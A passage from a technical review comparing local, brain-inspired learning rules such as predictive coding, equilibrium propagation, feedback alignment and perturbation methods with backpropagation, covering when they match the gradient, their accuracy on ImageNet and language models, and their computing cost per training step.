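| CIFAR-10 | 80.36% | 86.41% | 86.98% |
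| CIFAR-100 | 55.94% | 62.40% | 63.58% |
| ImageNet (top-1) | 26.08% | 53.71% | 58.84% |

ResNet-50 trained with the method reached 73.14% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.99% for backpropagation. This is the highest ImageNet accuracy for any rule with a Hebbian component in this section, but it doesn't show that Hebbian learning scales, because the method still runs a full backward pass to get the signs of the weight updates. The Hebbian update sizes do contribute something, since ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.72% to 63.22% when every update had the same size and took only its sign from the gradient. That comparison is harsh on sign-based methods, which normally use momentum and other corrections.

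### Eligibility traces and e-prop

Rewards often arrive seconds after the activity that earned them, when x and y have already changed. An eligibility trace z solves this by giving each synapse a fading record of its recent Hebbian products:

z ← λz + x y

Δw = η M z

If λ is 0.9 and the reward comes ten steps later, 35% of the original product remains for M to modulate. The trace reflects when the synapse was active, but M still doesn't indicate whether that synapse's activity helped.

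E-prop, which Guillaume Bellec and colleagues introduced for recurrent networks of spiking neurons, uses a more informative signal. In a recurrent network, activity feeds back into the network at later moments, so backpropagation has to store the whole sequence and work through it in reverse. E-prop instead approximates the gradient as a sum over time:

∂L/∂w ≈ Σ_t (learning signal at t) × (eligibility trace at t)

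In e-prop, each synapse keeps a trace of how its weight has affected the receiving neuron so far, and can update this trace as time passes. The learning signal can be the current output errors sent through random feedback weights, as in direct feedback alignment. E-prop avoids the backward pass through time by leaving out effects that travel through other neurons and influence the output later, so it loses part of the gradient.

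### BrainProp

BrainProp combines a broadcast reward signal with feedback from the output that the network chose. The network picks one output s, treats its activation y_s as the expected reward, and receives a reward r of 1 if the choice was correct and 0 otherwise. The third factor is the reward prediction error, M = r − y_s. Only the weights into the chosen output change, and the hidden weights change by

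ΔW1 = η M (w_s ⊙ φ′(a)) xᵀ

where w_s contains the feedback weights from the chosen output to the hidden units. This feedback distinguishes units that supported the choice from units that opposed it, which a broadcast signal alone cannot do. It also requires the feedback weights to match the forward ones, although this match can emerge during learning.

The update is exactly the part of backpropagation's update that comes from one output's error. If the network tried every output once on the same image before changing any weights, the updates would add up to backpropagation's, but in practice it tries only one. Suppose the outputs for three classes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the second class is correct. The network chooses the first and gets no reward, so M is −0.6. It learns to lower the first output but not which of the others to raise.

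This makes learning slow when there are many classes. In *Curriculum Design for Scalable Biologically Plausible Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Van den Berg, Roelfsema and Bohte trained a nine-layer network on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Plain BrainProp averaged 6.4% top-1 accuracy over five runs, several of which collapsed. They then introduced the classes one at a time, adding the next when the network classified at least 75% of recent examples of the newest class correctly or reached a time limit. After this curriculum and further training on the full dataset, BrainProp reached 30.2% with no collapses.

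Backpropagation reached 35.9% without the curriculum and 43.4% with it. With the curriculum, it needed 83 passes through the data, compared with 478 for BrainProp. The curriculum fixed BrainProp's instability but still left it at a disadvantage to backpropagation.

### Why perturbation gets noisier as networks grow

A network can also learn from a single reward or loss by making random changes and checking whether the result improves. Weight perturbation adds noise to the weights, and node perturbation adds it to the units. Neither method needs feedback weights. The gradient check on the toy network in the first section worked in much the same way, with a small change to w1.

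With many units, the loss reflects all the random changes at once. Let g be the gradient with respect to n perturbed quantities, and let each receive independent Gaussian noise ξ_i with variance σ². For small noise, the loss changes by ΔL ≈ Σ g_j ξ_j, and the estimate for quantity i is

ĝ_i = ΔL ξ_i/σ² = g_i ξ_i²/σ² + Σ_{j≠i} g_j ξ_j ξ_i/σ²

The first term averages g_i. The sum averages zero, but in any single trial it adds interference from all the other units. The variance of the first term is 2g_i², and that of the sum is Σ_{j≠i} g_j². Adding these up over all n quantities and averaging K trials gives a total variance of

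(n + 1)‖g‖²/K

With 1,000 units and one trial, the variance is about 1,000 times the squared length of the gradient, and the typical cosine between estimate and gradient is about 1/√1000, or 0.03. To keep the noise in the estimate constant, the number of trials must grow in proportion to n. *An Educated Guess* (2026) and *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reach the same conclusion for weight perturbation. The latter adds that low-rank perturbations take less computation but don't change this growth. Changing the size of the perturbations doesn't help either, because σ cancels out. In *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), the alignment between the updates and those of backpropagation was completely stable for noise variances from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴.

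Node perturbation reduces the variance because networks have far fewer units than weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but perturbing its outputs takes only 1,000 random numbers. Each synapse then multiplies its unit's estimate by its own input, which makes the variance about a thousand times lower. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) adds noise to neurons for this reason. The variance still rises with the width of the layer. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) derives this result and checks it in simulations with up to 256 hidden units.

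*An Educated Guess* lists cases where the advantage over weight perturbation shrinks. If the network gets one reward for a whole batch, the noise from different examples interferes. Perturbing several layers at once adds interference between layers. Convolutional layers share weights, so the nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter can produce 1,024 activations on a 32 by 32 image.

### Reconstructing backpropagation from noise

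Noise can be more informative if the network compares it with the next layer's activity instead of the final loss. Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, uses units that output 0 or 1 and fire only when noise is present. The network runs 64 times on each input and averages the results. These runs also serve as a weight mirror, without a separate mirroring phase. The network estimates each forward weight from a unit's firing h and a summed input a in the next layer:

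Ŵ_ji = Cov(a_j, h_i)/Var(h_i)

The network passes errors backward through Ŵᵀ and estimates the slope of each unit's response from the same noisy runs. It can pool all its runs to estimate the weights because they are the same for every input, but it can't do this when it estimates a gradient by comparing noise with the loss, since the gradient changes with the input.

Ikemoto's method learned to reproduce a sine curve with a squared error of 0.00056, matching backpropagation to within the variation between runs. Correlating each unit's firing with the loss gave an error of 0.035 on the same task. Across four small tasks, node perturbation's error was about 50 to 430 times that of Ikemoto's method.

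With two hidden layers and 1,000 MNIST training images, the method reached 88.7% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for backpropagation. With four hidden layers, it reached 86.3%, compared with 88.2%. The lowest gradient cosine in any hidden layer fell from 0.80 to 0.38, because noise from lower layers makes the units above fluctuate together, which mixes their weights in the covariance. Repeating the same noise patterns in the lower layers during measurement kept the cosine above 0.8 and raised accuracy with four layers to 87.1%. Ikemoto does not present the stored weight estimates or the error calculation as a model of biological circuits. Noise can therefore replace weight transport in small networks, but the learning rule is still essentially backpropagation.

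### Dendritic localised learning

Like the earlier models of pyramidal neurons, the method that Lv and colleagues propose keeps forward and feedback signals in separate dendrites. The lower dendrites hold the activation h, and the upper ones hold an expected activation ĥ. The cell body computes the difference, ε = ĥ − h. The expected activation keeps changing until

ε_l = B_l (ε_{l+1} ⊙ φ′(a_{l+1}))

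This is backpropagation's formula with learned feedback weights B. The forward weights then change as in predictive coding, and B changes at the same time.

The method aims to meet three criteria: forward and feedback weights differ, errors are local, and learning needs no separate phases. Lv and colleagues found that existing rules that met all three tended to perform much worse than backpropagation. They report that their own method performs comparably to backpropagation on image recognition, text prediction and time-series forecasting. The method is least certain to meet the third criterion, because it assumes that a neuron can keep h and ĥ separate while both signals flow, and ĥ still needs time to settle before the error is accurate.

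### Searching for rules automatically

People designed all the rules above, but Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, used an algorithm to search for rules. They gave each layer a list of simple expressions built from up to four nearby quantities, such as yᵀWx. With x and y held fixed, the gradient of this expression with respect to W is Hebb's product, y xᵀ. Each layer's local loss is the sum of its expressions, each multiplied by a coefficient. The algorithm trains many small networks on these losses, measures the final error on the real task, and adjusts the coefficients by backpropagating through up to 500 training steps. The search therefore requires backpropagation, but the discovered rule can train a network without a full backward pass.

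The main test used a single row of pixels from each MNIST image, with random sign changes so that a linear classifier could not solve the task. Perin and colleagues found the rule using digits 0 to 4 and tested it on digits 5 to 9. The first of three layers could use its own quantities and those of the second layer, but not the labels.

| Treatment of the first layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71% |
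| Fixed at the principal components | 68% |
| Discovered rule | 67% |
| Fixed at random weights | 63% |

The discovered rule clearly improved on random weights, but not on the principal components, which Sanger's 1989 rule would find without a search. Several terms in its formula contain the second layer's weights and activity. Perin and colleagues interpret these terms as a substitute for backpropagation's feedback.

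The search also tested whether such feedback is necessary. Rules that could use the next layer did better at classification than rules confined to one layer, but not at reconstructing the input. This agrees with Pierre Baldi and Peter Sadowski's theoretical argument that supervised learning in deep networks needs a channel that carries information backward. However, the discovered rules were worse when every layer could use the whole network above it, even though the options for classification then included backpropagation's own loss. The search evidently misses better rules, so 67% is not an upper limit for local learning on this task.

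## When a local rule computes the same gradient as backpropagation

Predictive coding, equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning all send information backward by letting activations settle. Researchers have proved that each can reproduce backpropagation's gradient, but only under certain conditions, some of which would be hard for a brain to meet.

### The conditions for a match

Xie and Seung's 2003 proof applies to contrastive Hebbian learning when the feedback connections are much weaker than the forward ones. In the toy network with x = 1, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 2 and a target of 0, backpropagation changes w1 by −2η and w2 by −0.5η. If the feedback connection has κ = 0.01 times the strength of w2, the free network settles at h ≈ 0.521 and y ≈ 1.042, and clamping the output at 0 lowers h to 0.5. Comparing the two states gives updates of −0.0208η for w1 and −0.543η for w2. The update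 to w2 is close to backpropagation's, and so is the update to w1 after dividing by κ, which gives −2.08η.

Each extra layer weakens the signal by another factor of κ. With ten layers of weights, the first layer's learning rate would have to be 10¹⁸ times the last layer's, and even slight noise would obscure the signal.

Whittington and Bogacz's 2017 result for predictive coding depends on variances. The energy can divide each layer's squared error by a variance that represents how unreliable the predictions for that layer are. Zahid, Guo and Fountas explain in *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) that predictive coding matches backpropagation only if the hidden activations end close to their forward-pass values. Making the output variance much larger than the others keeps them close, but the learning rates must rise to compensate. Whittington and Bogacz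 used a factor of 100 for a small network. In the toy network, that factor gives updates of −1.92η and −0.46η, compared with −0.4η and −0.02η for ordinary predictive coding.

The two rules also agree when the output error is zero, but only because neither changes any weights. They differ even when the error is small. If the target in the toy network is 0.99, backpropagation's updates are −0.02η and −0.005η, and predictive coding's are still about a fifth as large.

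In 2020, Song and colleagues found a version of predictive coding that matches backpropagation exactly. Their method, zero-divergence inference learning, starts from the forward pass, uses a settling step of size 1, and changes each layer's weights when the error first reaches that layer. In the toy network, clamping the output immediately creates an output error of −1, so w2 changes by −0.5η. One settling step then moves h from 0.5 to −1.5, which leaves a hidden error of −2, so w1 changes by −2η. The change to w1 must happen at this step, because the next one would move h to 6.5 and reverse the sign of the hidden error. *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) extended the result to those architectures.

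Another exact version holds every prediction and slope at its forward-pass value while the activations settle. The output error in the toy network then stays at −1, and the hidden error settles at −2. In *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) extended this approach from layered networks to computation graphs, which represent programs as networks of elementary operations. They gave the result of each operation its own error unit and proved that the settled errors equal the gradients for any graph of differentiable operations. They checked the proof on the branching function tan(√(θv)) + sin(v²), and the errors quickly converged to the gradient computed by standard software. Their convolutional and recurrent networks performed about as well as versions trained by backpropagation.

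### The infinitesimal inference limit

Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, showed that most of these results follow from a single property of networks that settle. As in equilibrium propagation, the total energy is F = E + βL, where β sets the strength of the target's influence. For predictive coding with one hidden layer, the internal energy E and the loss L are:

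E = ½‖h − φ(W1 x)‖²

L = ½‖t − W2 h‖²

Without the target, the network settles at h₀ = φ(W1 x), where the internal energy and its slope are both zero. When the target's influence turns on, the hidden activations begin to move at the rate

dh/dt = −∂E/∂h − β ∂L/∂h = −β W2ᵀ e

The internal energy contributes nothing when the activations start to move, so they first move directly down the gradient of the loss. Zero-divergence inference learning uses this first movement, which is why it matches backpropagation's gradient exactly and requires strict timing.

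Letting the network settle again removes the need for precise timing but makes the match approximate. At the new settled state h*, the two slopes cancel:

h* − h₀ = β W2ᵀ (t − W2 h*)

If β is small, h* is close to h₀, and the right-hand side is −β W2ᵀ e plus terms of order β². The left-hand side is the hidden layer's prediction error. Dividing it by β and using it in predictive coding's weight update gives

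ΔW1 = −η (W2ᵀ e ⊙ φ′(a)) xᵀ + terms of order β

The first term is backpropagation's update, and the same steps work for W2. In the toy network, the updates (without the factor η) approach backpropagation's as β falls:

| β | Update to w1 | Update to w2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary predictive coding) | −0.400 | −0.020 |
| 0.1 | −1.429 | −0.255 |
| 0.01 | −1.923 | −0.462 |
| 0.001 | −1.992 | −0.496 |
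| Backpropagation | −2 | −0.5 |

Millidge and colleagues call the case where the target barely changes the activations the infinitesimal inference limit. Equilibrium propagation approaches this limit by nudging the output weakly toward the target. Xie and Seung, and Whittington and Bogacz, instead clamped the output to the target but weakened its effect on the layers below. When the states the network settles into with and without the target are close, the error in the gradient should grow in proportion to the distance between them. Simulations of small networks mostly confirmed this.

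The theory also led to a new rule, PC-Nudge, which is predictive coding with a small β. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained with β = 0.01 reached almost the same accuracy as one trained by backpropagation, and the cosine similarity between its gradient and backpropagation's never fell below 0.999.

The local rule computes the gradient for the output the network settles to. In a predictive-coding network, that output is what an ordinary forward pass would produce, so the gradient matches backpropagation's. In a Hopfield network, feedback also shapes the free state, so the gradient matches that of recurrent backpropagation.

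### Backpropagation with extra steps

Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, argues that the exact versions are backpropagation in another form. When the predictions are fixed, the changing activations serve only to compute the errors. If the settling step is 1, each layer's error stays at zero until the signal from the layer above arrives, then becomes backpropagation's δ and stays there. Removing the steps that change nothing leaves the standard backward pass. Any circuit that could run this method could also run backpropagation directly.

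The extra steps take time. Rosenbaum measured these training times on a five-layer network for MNIST and a six-layer network for CIFAR-10:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 8 s | 58 s |
| Fixed predictions, step size 1 | 13 s | 300 s |
| Fixed predictions, 20 steps of 0.1 | 29 s | 848 s |
| Ordinary predictive coding, 20 steps of 0.1 | 31 s | Did not converge |

The argument doesn't apply to ordinary predictive coding, whose updates differ from the gradient. On MNIST, it was still about as accurate as backpropagation. When the network settled for more than 100 steps, the updates in the last two layers came close to the gradient, but those in the first two layers remained substantially different.

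Zahid and colleagues proved that the two exact versions can't run faster than backpropagation, whatever the step size, even though all the layers update in parallel during settling. The error moves back only one layer per step, and each step takes as long as the slowest layer. Suppose a network has ten layers, and the backward computation takes 1 millisecond in nine of them and 5 in the other. Backpropagation's backward pass takes 14 milliseconds, while ten parallel settling steps take 50. If every layer takes the same time, settling can at best match backpropagation's speed. When Zahid and colleagues used fewer settling steps than layers, the gradient cosine dropped rapidly.

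This proof is based on the number of separate steps on a digital computer, so it doesn't rule out a speed advantage for analogue circuits that settle physically. The direct feedback that Casnici and colleagues added to predictive coding also avoids the delay, but the gradient then no longer exactly matches backpropagation's.

### What exactness costs in plausibility

The conditions under which a local rule matches backpropagation bring back some of the problems that made backpropagation implausible. Fixed predictions require each neuron to remember its forward-pass activation, and the slope of its activation function at that point, while its activity changes. Timed updates require a control signal to reach each layer at the right step, although Song and colleagues also proposed a version that triggers its own updates. Weak feedback and weak nudging avoid both requirements, but they produce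 signals so small that neural noise could easily obscure them.

Making predictive coding match backpropagation exactly also removes much of the original theory. In standard predictive coding, the hidden activations are estimates of uncertain causes, and settling revises them given new evidence. As the output variance grows relative to the others, the model approaches one in which the input completely determines the hidden activations, leaving nothing to infer. When the predictions are held fixed, settling no longer descends the energy that justified the method.

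Defenders of predictive coding have several replies. *Relaxing the Constraints on Predictive Coding Models* (2020) stresses that dedicated error neurons carry the error from layer to layer, so no synapse needs information from a distant part of the network. Zahid and colleagues, though generally critical, think predictive coding's need for symmetric weights may be easier to meet than backpropagation's need for weight transport. The two matching connections join the same pair of neurons, so a Hebbian rule with decay could align them, as in the Kolen–Pollack rule. The survey *Predictive Coding* (2022) points to advantages unrelated to the gradient. The same network can classify, generate data and retrieve memories, and its connections can form any pattern, including loops.

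A proposed circuit that turns out to run backpropagation is a success if the aim is to show that neurons could compute the gradient. Rosenbaum's objection is stronger against the claim that the brain uses a more plausible alternative to backpropagation. The circuit then has to meet the same tests as any other proposal for running backpropagation in neurons, even if it is called predictive coding.

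The equivalence also affects what neuroscientists should look for. In a 19-layer image classifier, Rosenbaum found that prediction errors were largest around the object named by the label, even when the network had recognised it. Errors that behave like gradients are large wherever a change in activity would affect the loss, whether or not the input is surprising. Neurons that respond to surprise are therefore not necessarily evidence that the brain computes gradients.

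### Predictive coding away from the limit

With β = 1, the hidden activations settle where they minimise

L(h) + ½‖h − h₀‖²

The first term is the loss that the hidden activations h would produce, and the second penalises moving far from the forward pass. At the minimum, h* equals h₀ minus the slope of the loss at h*. Settling is therefore one step of implicit gradient descent on the activations, which uses the slope at the end of the step, whereas ordinary gradient descent uses the slope at the start. In the toy network, an ordinary step of size 1 would take h from 0.5 to −1.5, giving an output of −3 and raising the loss from 0.5 to 4.5. The implicit step takes h to 0.1 and lowers the loss to 0.02.

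In 2022, Nicholas Alonso and colleagues extended this reading to the weights, showing that a variant of predictive coding approximates implicit gradient descent on them and equals it under certain limits. Implicit steps remain stable at high learning rates. With a loss of ½w² and a learning rate of 3, ordinary gradient descent takes a weight from 1 to −2, then 4, then −8. An implicit step solves w′ = w − 3w′, which takes the weight from 1 to 0.25 and then to about 0.06. Zahid and colleagues accept that these methods worked better with high learning rates and when learning from one example at a time. They question whether the advantage would remain in a comparison with momentum or Adam, standard improvements to gradient descent that also reduce instability.

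Francesco Innocenti, Ryan Singh and Christopher Buckley described predictive coding in 2023 as a trust-region method, which limits each step to a neighbourhood where its estimate of the loss is reliable. The distance penalty has a similar effect, shortening the step most where the output is most sensitive. With one hidden unit, the change in h is proportional to w2/(1 + w2²), compared with w2 in backpropagation. This factor is about 0.099 whether w2 is 0.1 or 10, so it nearly matches backpropagation for the small weight but is about 100 times smaller for the large one.

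With more units, the penalty also changes the direction of the update. In the earlier example of two hidden units with weights of 2 and 0.5 to their own outputs, the error signal was (2, 0.5) for backpropagation and (0.5, 2) for target propagation. For predictive coding it is (0.4, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.86 with each. As β increases, its direction moves away from backpropagation's and toward target propagation's.

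Away from the limit, the weight updates follow the gradient of the settled energy instead of the loss. Both are zero when the network fits every example, but their minima can differ when it can't fit them all. Suppose the toy network sees x = 1 with a target of 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Any weights that give an output of 0.5 minimise the loss. The settled energy is the loss divided by 1 + w2², so it can keep falling as w2 grows and w1 shrinks, even if the output stays at 0.5.

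### Three relations to the gradient

The main rules fall into three groups according to how their updates relate to backpropagation's gradient:

| Relation to the gradient | Rules |
|---|---|
| Same gradient in a limit | Equilibrium propagation; contrastive Hebbian learning with weak feedback; predictive coding with weak nudging, fixed predictions or timed updates; Kolen–Pollack and the weight mirror; weight and node perturbation |
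| Biased but correlated direction | Feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment; sign symmetry; error diffusion; difference target propagation; e-prop; ordinary predictive coding |
| Different objective | Forward-forward; local cross-entropy; Oja's rule, BCM and SoftHebb |

Each rule approaches backpropagation's gradient in a different limit. Kolen–Pollack and the weight mirror approach it as their feedback weights come to match the forward weights. Perturbation methods reach it on average as the noise gets smaller, but may need a very large number of trials. In all these cases, a designer can get closer to the gradient by using more time or precision.

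A biased rule still uses the output error for the whole task, but extra computation doesn't remove its bias. As with random feedback, a small enough update lowers the loss if its direction is less than 90° from that of steepest descent.

Forward-forward and Hebbian layers are trained on their own objectives, so their updates help with the task only to the extent that those objectives agree with it. No setting makes these updates converge to backpropagation's gradient. Ordinary predictive coding is a borderline case because it does gradient descent on a modified objective that stays close to the original loss when the network fits its data well.

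*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* makes a similar distinction, classifying equilibrium propagation, and predictive coding under the conditions for equivalence, as "approximate or implicit gradient" methods.

These distinctions matter for claims that brain-inspired learning will supersede today's networks. The 2022 survey suggests that such rules could "advance beyond current deep learning technologies", and Montanari and colleagues present energy-based models as a way to move beyond approaches based on backpropagation. A rule that matches the gradient could make new hardware practical, which might change who can train networks and at what cost. But with the same architecture, data, loss and starting weights, it would produce nearly the same network, because it changes only how the gradient is obtained. In Rosenbaum's MNIST test of the exact version, the training curves differed from backpropagation's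 about as much as two runs of the same algorithm with the same random seed differed from each other.

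## Accuracy, model size and computing cost compared

A rule that reproduces backpropagation's gradient in a small network may still be too slow or too unstable to train a large one. Before 2018, researchers had tried most of the alternatives only on MNIST or similarly easy tasks, usually in fully connected networks. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) compared several of them on tasks up to full-size ImageNet, where none came close to backpropagation. Four of its six authors, including Hinton and Lillicrap, later argued in *Backpropagation and the Brain* that brains might nonetheless approximate the gradient.

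### The first common test

Bartunov and colleagues argued that the brain's learning rule must be powerful as well as consistent with anatomy, because people learn many difficult tasks that evolution did not prepare them for. Their argument is a reason to test theories of the brain on image benchmarks, though it isn't obvious that such a theory should have to do well on them.

"Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures" compared backpropagation with feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment and several versions of difference target propagation. The original version of difference target propagation still used the gradient to set the target for the last hidden layer, so the paper added a simplified version that did not. The simplified version's targets carry little information, because every image of a cat has the same correct output and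 a learned inverse cannot turn that one output into a different target for each image. On CIFAR-10, adding 512 extra outputs that carried random features of the hidden layer improved accuracy considerably.

They also removed weight sharing, because brains have no known way to copy a filter from one part of the visual field to another. In the resulting locally connected layers, each unit still sees only a small patch of the image, but every position learns its own filter. The test errors on ImageNet were:

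| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, convolutional | 63.93% | 40.17% |
| Backpropagation, locally connected | 71.43% | 49.07% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.08% | 82.54% |
| Difference target propagation | 98.34% | 94.56% |
| Simplified difference target propagation | 99.28% | 97.15% |

Guessing would give a top-1 error of 99.9%, so target propagation learned almost nothing. Feedback alignment reached 6.9% accuracy, about a quarter of the 28.6% that backpropagation reached on the same network. Direct feedback alignment did not run because the network ran out of memory on a 16 GB graphics processor (GPU). The method needs a weight from each of the 1,000 outputs to every hidden unit, and the first hidden layer had about 150,000 units, so that layer alone needed 150 million feedback weights.

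Bartunov and colleagues concluded that these rules do not scale without modification, but they thought it premature to rule out target propagation because deep networks might need more careful tuning. The baseline was also weak compared with a ResNet-18 trained by backpropagation, which classifies 67% to 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The finding is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests, since the test shows only which rules failed in a fairly small network without weight sharing.

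### The largest results since then

Rules that learn their feedback weights matched backpropagation on ImageNet in 2019, and equilibrium propagation came close in June 2026. The largest language model in the table below comes from *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which splits a transformer into modules and trains each one to predict the next token. No module receives a gradient from the modules above it, but each still uses backpropagation internally.

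Each row gives the largest task with a usable comparison. The figures are top-1 accuracy unless otherwise noted, and each baseline comes from the same study as the result it is compared with.

| Family | Largest task | Result | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 9.5% | 66.9% | Xiao and colleagues, 2018 |
| Direct feedback alignment | Language models, up to 509 million parameters | Loss falls 9% per tenfold compute | Loss falls 15% | Filipovich and colleagues, 2022 |
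| Learned feedback (weight mirror) | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% | Akrout and colleagues, 2019 |
| Target propagation | ImageNet, locally connected | 1.7% | 28.6% | Bartunov and colleagues, 2018 |
| Predictive coding, rebalanced layers | Tiny ImageNet, 15 layers | 53.0% | 53.2% | Qi and colleagues, 2025 |
| Equilibrium propagation in a predictive-coding network | ImageNet, VGG10 | 66.2% | 67.7% | Kerjan and colleagues, 2026 |
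| Forward-forward | ImageNet, VGG8 | 23.0% | 46.2% | Gong and colleagues, 2025 |
| Local cross-entropy, 12-layer modules | Language model, 2 billion parameters | Perplexity 21.6 | Perplexity 20.9 | Yin and colleagues, 2026 |
| Hebbian without labels (SoftHebb) | ImageNet | 26.1% | 58.8% | Hua and colleagues, 2026 |
| Reward-modulated (BrainProp) | ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels | 30.2% | 43.4% | Van den Berg and colleagues |

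The baselines on ImageNet range from 28.6% to 77.1%, so the results are comparable only within a row. Even within a row, the gap can understate the accuracy lost by switching from backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation is 1.5 points behind backpropagation on VGG10, but backpropagation does about 9 points better on ResNet-50 than on VGG10. If a rule works only on the older kind of network, adopting it loses those points too. Kerjan and colleagues expect that deep residual networks with batch normalisation would improve their results but take much longer to settle.

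### What counts as a local rule

In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey from August 2026, Hadi Al Mubasher and Mariette Awad claim that the largest results all come from backpropagation or rules closely related to it. They separate rules that send an error signal back to earlier layers, such as feedback alignment and the weight mirror, from strictly local rules, which pass no error signal through the network. The strictly local rules include Hebbian rules and spike-timing-dependent plasticity. They would revise the claim if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet, or on a GPT-class language model, with comparable training compute.

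Some details of the survey need correcting. It lists no full ImageNet result for predictive coding or equilibrium propagation, although Kerjan and colleagues published one in June 2026, the month of the survey's last full search. For forward-forward, it compares an 11-layer network's accuracy of 26.21% with 76.21% for a ResNet-50 trained by backpropagation. Gong and colleagues' own comparison, which used the same network (VGG8) for both methods, found a much smaller gap, and their widened ResNet-18 reached 51.58%. The survey also classes dendritic rules as strictly local, but Lv and colleagues' dendritic localised learning passes each layer's error to the layer below through learned feedback weights.

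The main claim still holds after these corrections. The equilibrium propagation result comes close to backpropagation in accuracy, but its settling process sends errors through the transposed weights and needs far more computation. The language model of Yin and colleagues uses ordinary backpropagation across 12 layers at a time.

The survey's test may be very hard for any rule to pass. If Baldi and Sadowski are right that supervised learning in deep networks needs a channel that carries information backward, then a rule without one could succeed only when the features it learns happen to suit the task. In *NeuroTrain*, Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition. They call a rule local if it uses information available at the synapse, the neuron or the layer, and they allow local errors and modulatory signals. By that standard, forward-forward and e-prop are local, and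 the gap between local rules and backpropagation is a matter of degree.

### Language models

Before 2026, the largest language models in these comparisons had about half a billion parameters. Yin and colleagues, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained models of 340 million, 1.3 billion and 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. They believe theirs is the first local method to train a language model of more than a billion parameters from scratch.

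In earlier methods of this kind, each module has its own readout, the matrix that turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens and activations of width 2,048, one readout has 67 million weights. In SOLO, every module predicts through a read-only copy of the last module's readout, taken from the previous training step. The copy carries information from the top of the network to the bottom, but no error for the current example. At 1.3 billion parameters with two modules, sharing the readout lowered perplexity from 22.73 to 22.29. Part of the benefit seems to come from having every module use the same coordinates. In a 40-million-parameter model, giving every module the same random readout, rather than a different random one each, lowered perplexity by up to 12.

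| Parameters | Backpropagation | SOLO, two modules | SOLO, four modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

These are perplexities on text from Wikipedia. The gap between SOLO and backpropagation narrows from the smallest model to the largest, from 11.2% to 6.1% with four modules and from 3.6% to 3.1% with two. This is encouraging, since the gap widened with size for direct feedback alignment and forward-forward, but the trend may partly reflect the fixed amount of data. All the models saw the same 15 billion tokens, and backpropagation gained little from the step up to 2 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gap nearly closed between 1.3 and 2 billion parameters because backpropagation's perplexity rose from 20.0 to 22.7, while SOLO's with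 two modules hardly changed (22.8 and 23.0).

The results also provide little evidence about isolating single layers. Each model has 24 layers, so even the four-module version runs backpropagation across six at a time. Yin and colleagues did not try eight modules because the extra prediction heads would have added 89% to the computation per token in the smallest model.

These experiments are far smaller than current training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1, now two years old, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 200 times the parameters and 1,000 times the data of the largest SOLO model, so training it took roughly 200,000 times the computation.

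Evolution strategies, which are related to weight perturbation, have run on larger models. They try many random changes to the weights and move toward the ones that lower the loss. They need no backward pass, but engineers developed them for optimisation rather than as a theory of the brain. *EA4LLM* (2025) reports steady falls in the loss for models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with less than a quarter of the usual GPU memory for models of 4 billion parameters or more.

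A falling loss is only weak evidence that a method trains well, though. The method mostly used 30 random changes per update. With 32 billion weights, the variance formula for weight perturbation implies that the resulting estimate typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.00003 with the gradient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining needs large populations of random changes, although small populations can be enough to fine-tune a model already trained with backpropagation.

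### The cost of a training step

A simple way to compare how much computation learning rules need is to count operations per weight for each example. A forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Sending errors back takes another two, and so does computing the weight updates. The counts below leave out minor computation, such as generating random numbers.

| Rule | Count | Operations per weight |
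|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, feedback alignment | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Forward-forward with false data | 2 × (2 + 2) | 8 |
| Equilibrium propagation, random sign, 10 iterations | 2 + 10 × 4 + 2 | 44 |
| Equilibrium propagation, centred, 10 iterations each way | 2 + 20 × 4 + 2 × 2 | 86 |
| Weight perturbation, 30 trials | 30 × 2 | 60 |

Forward-forward skips the backward pass but does everything else twice, so it takes more computation than backpropagation. If each settling iteration in equilibrium propagation takes as much computation as one forward pass plus one pass of errors, training should take about 7 and 14 times as long as with backpropagation. The measured times on ImageNet were 6.7 and 12 times as long, so the number of settling iterations explains nearly all of the slowdown.

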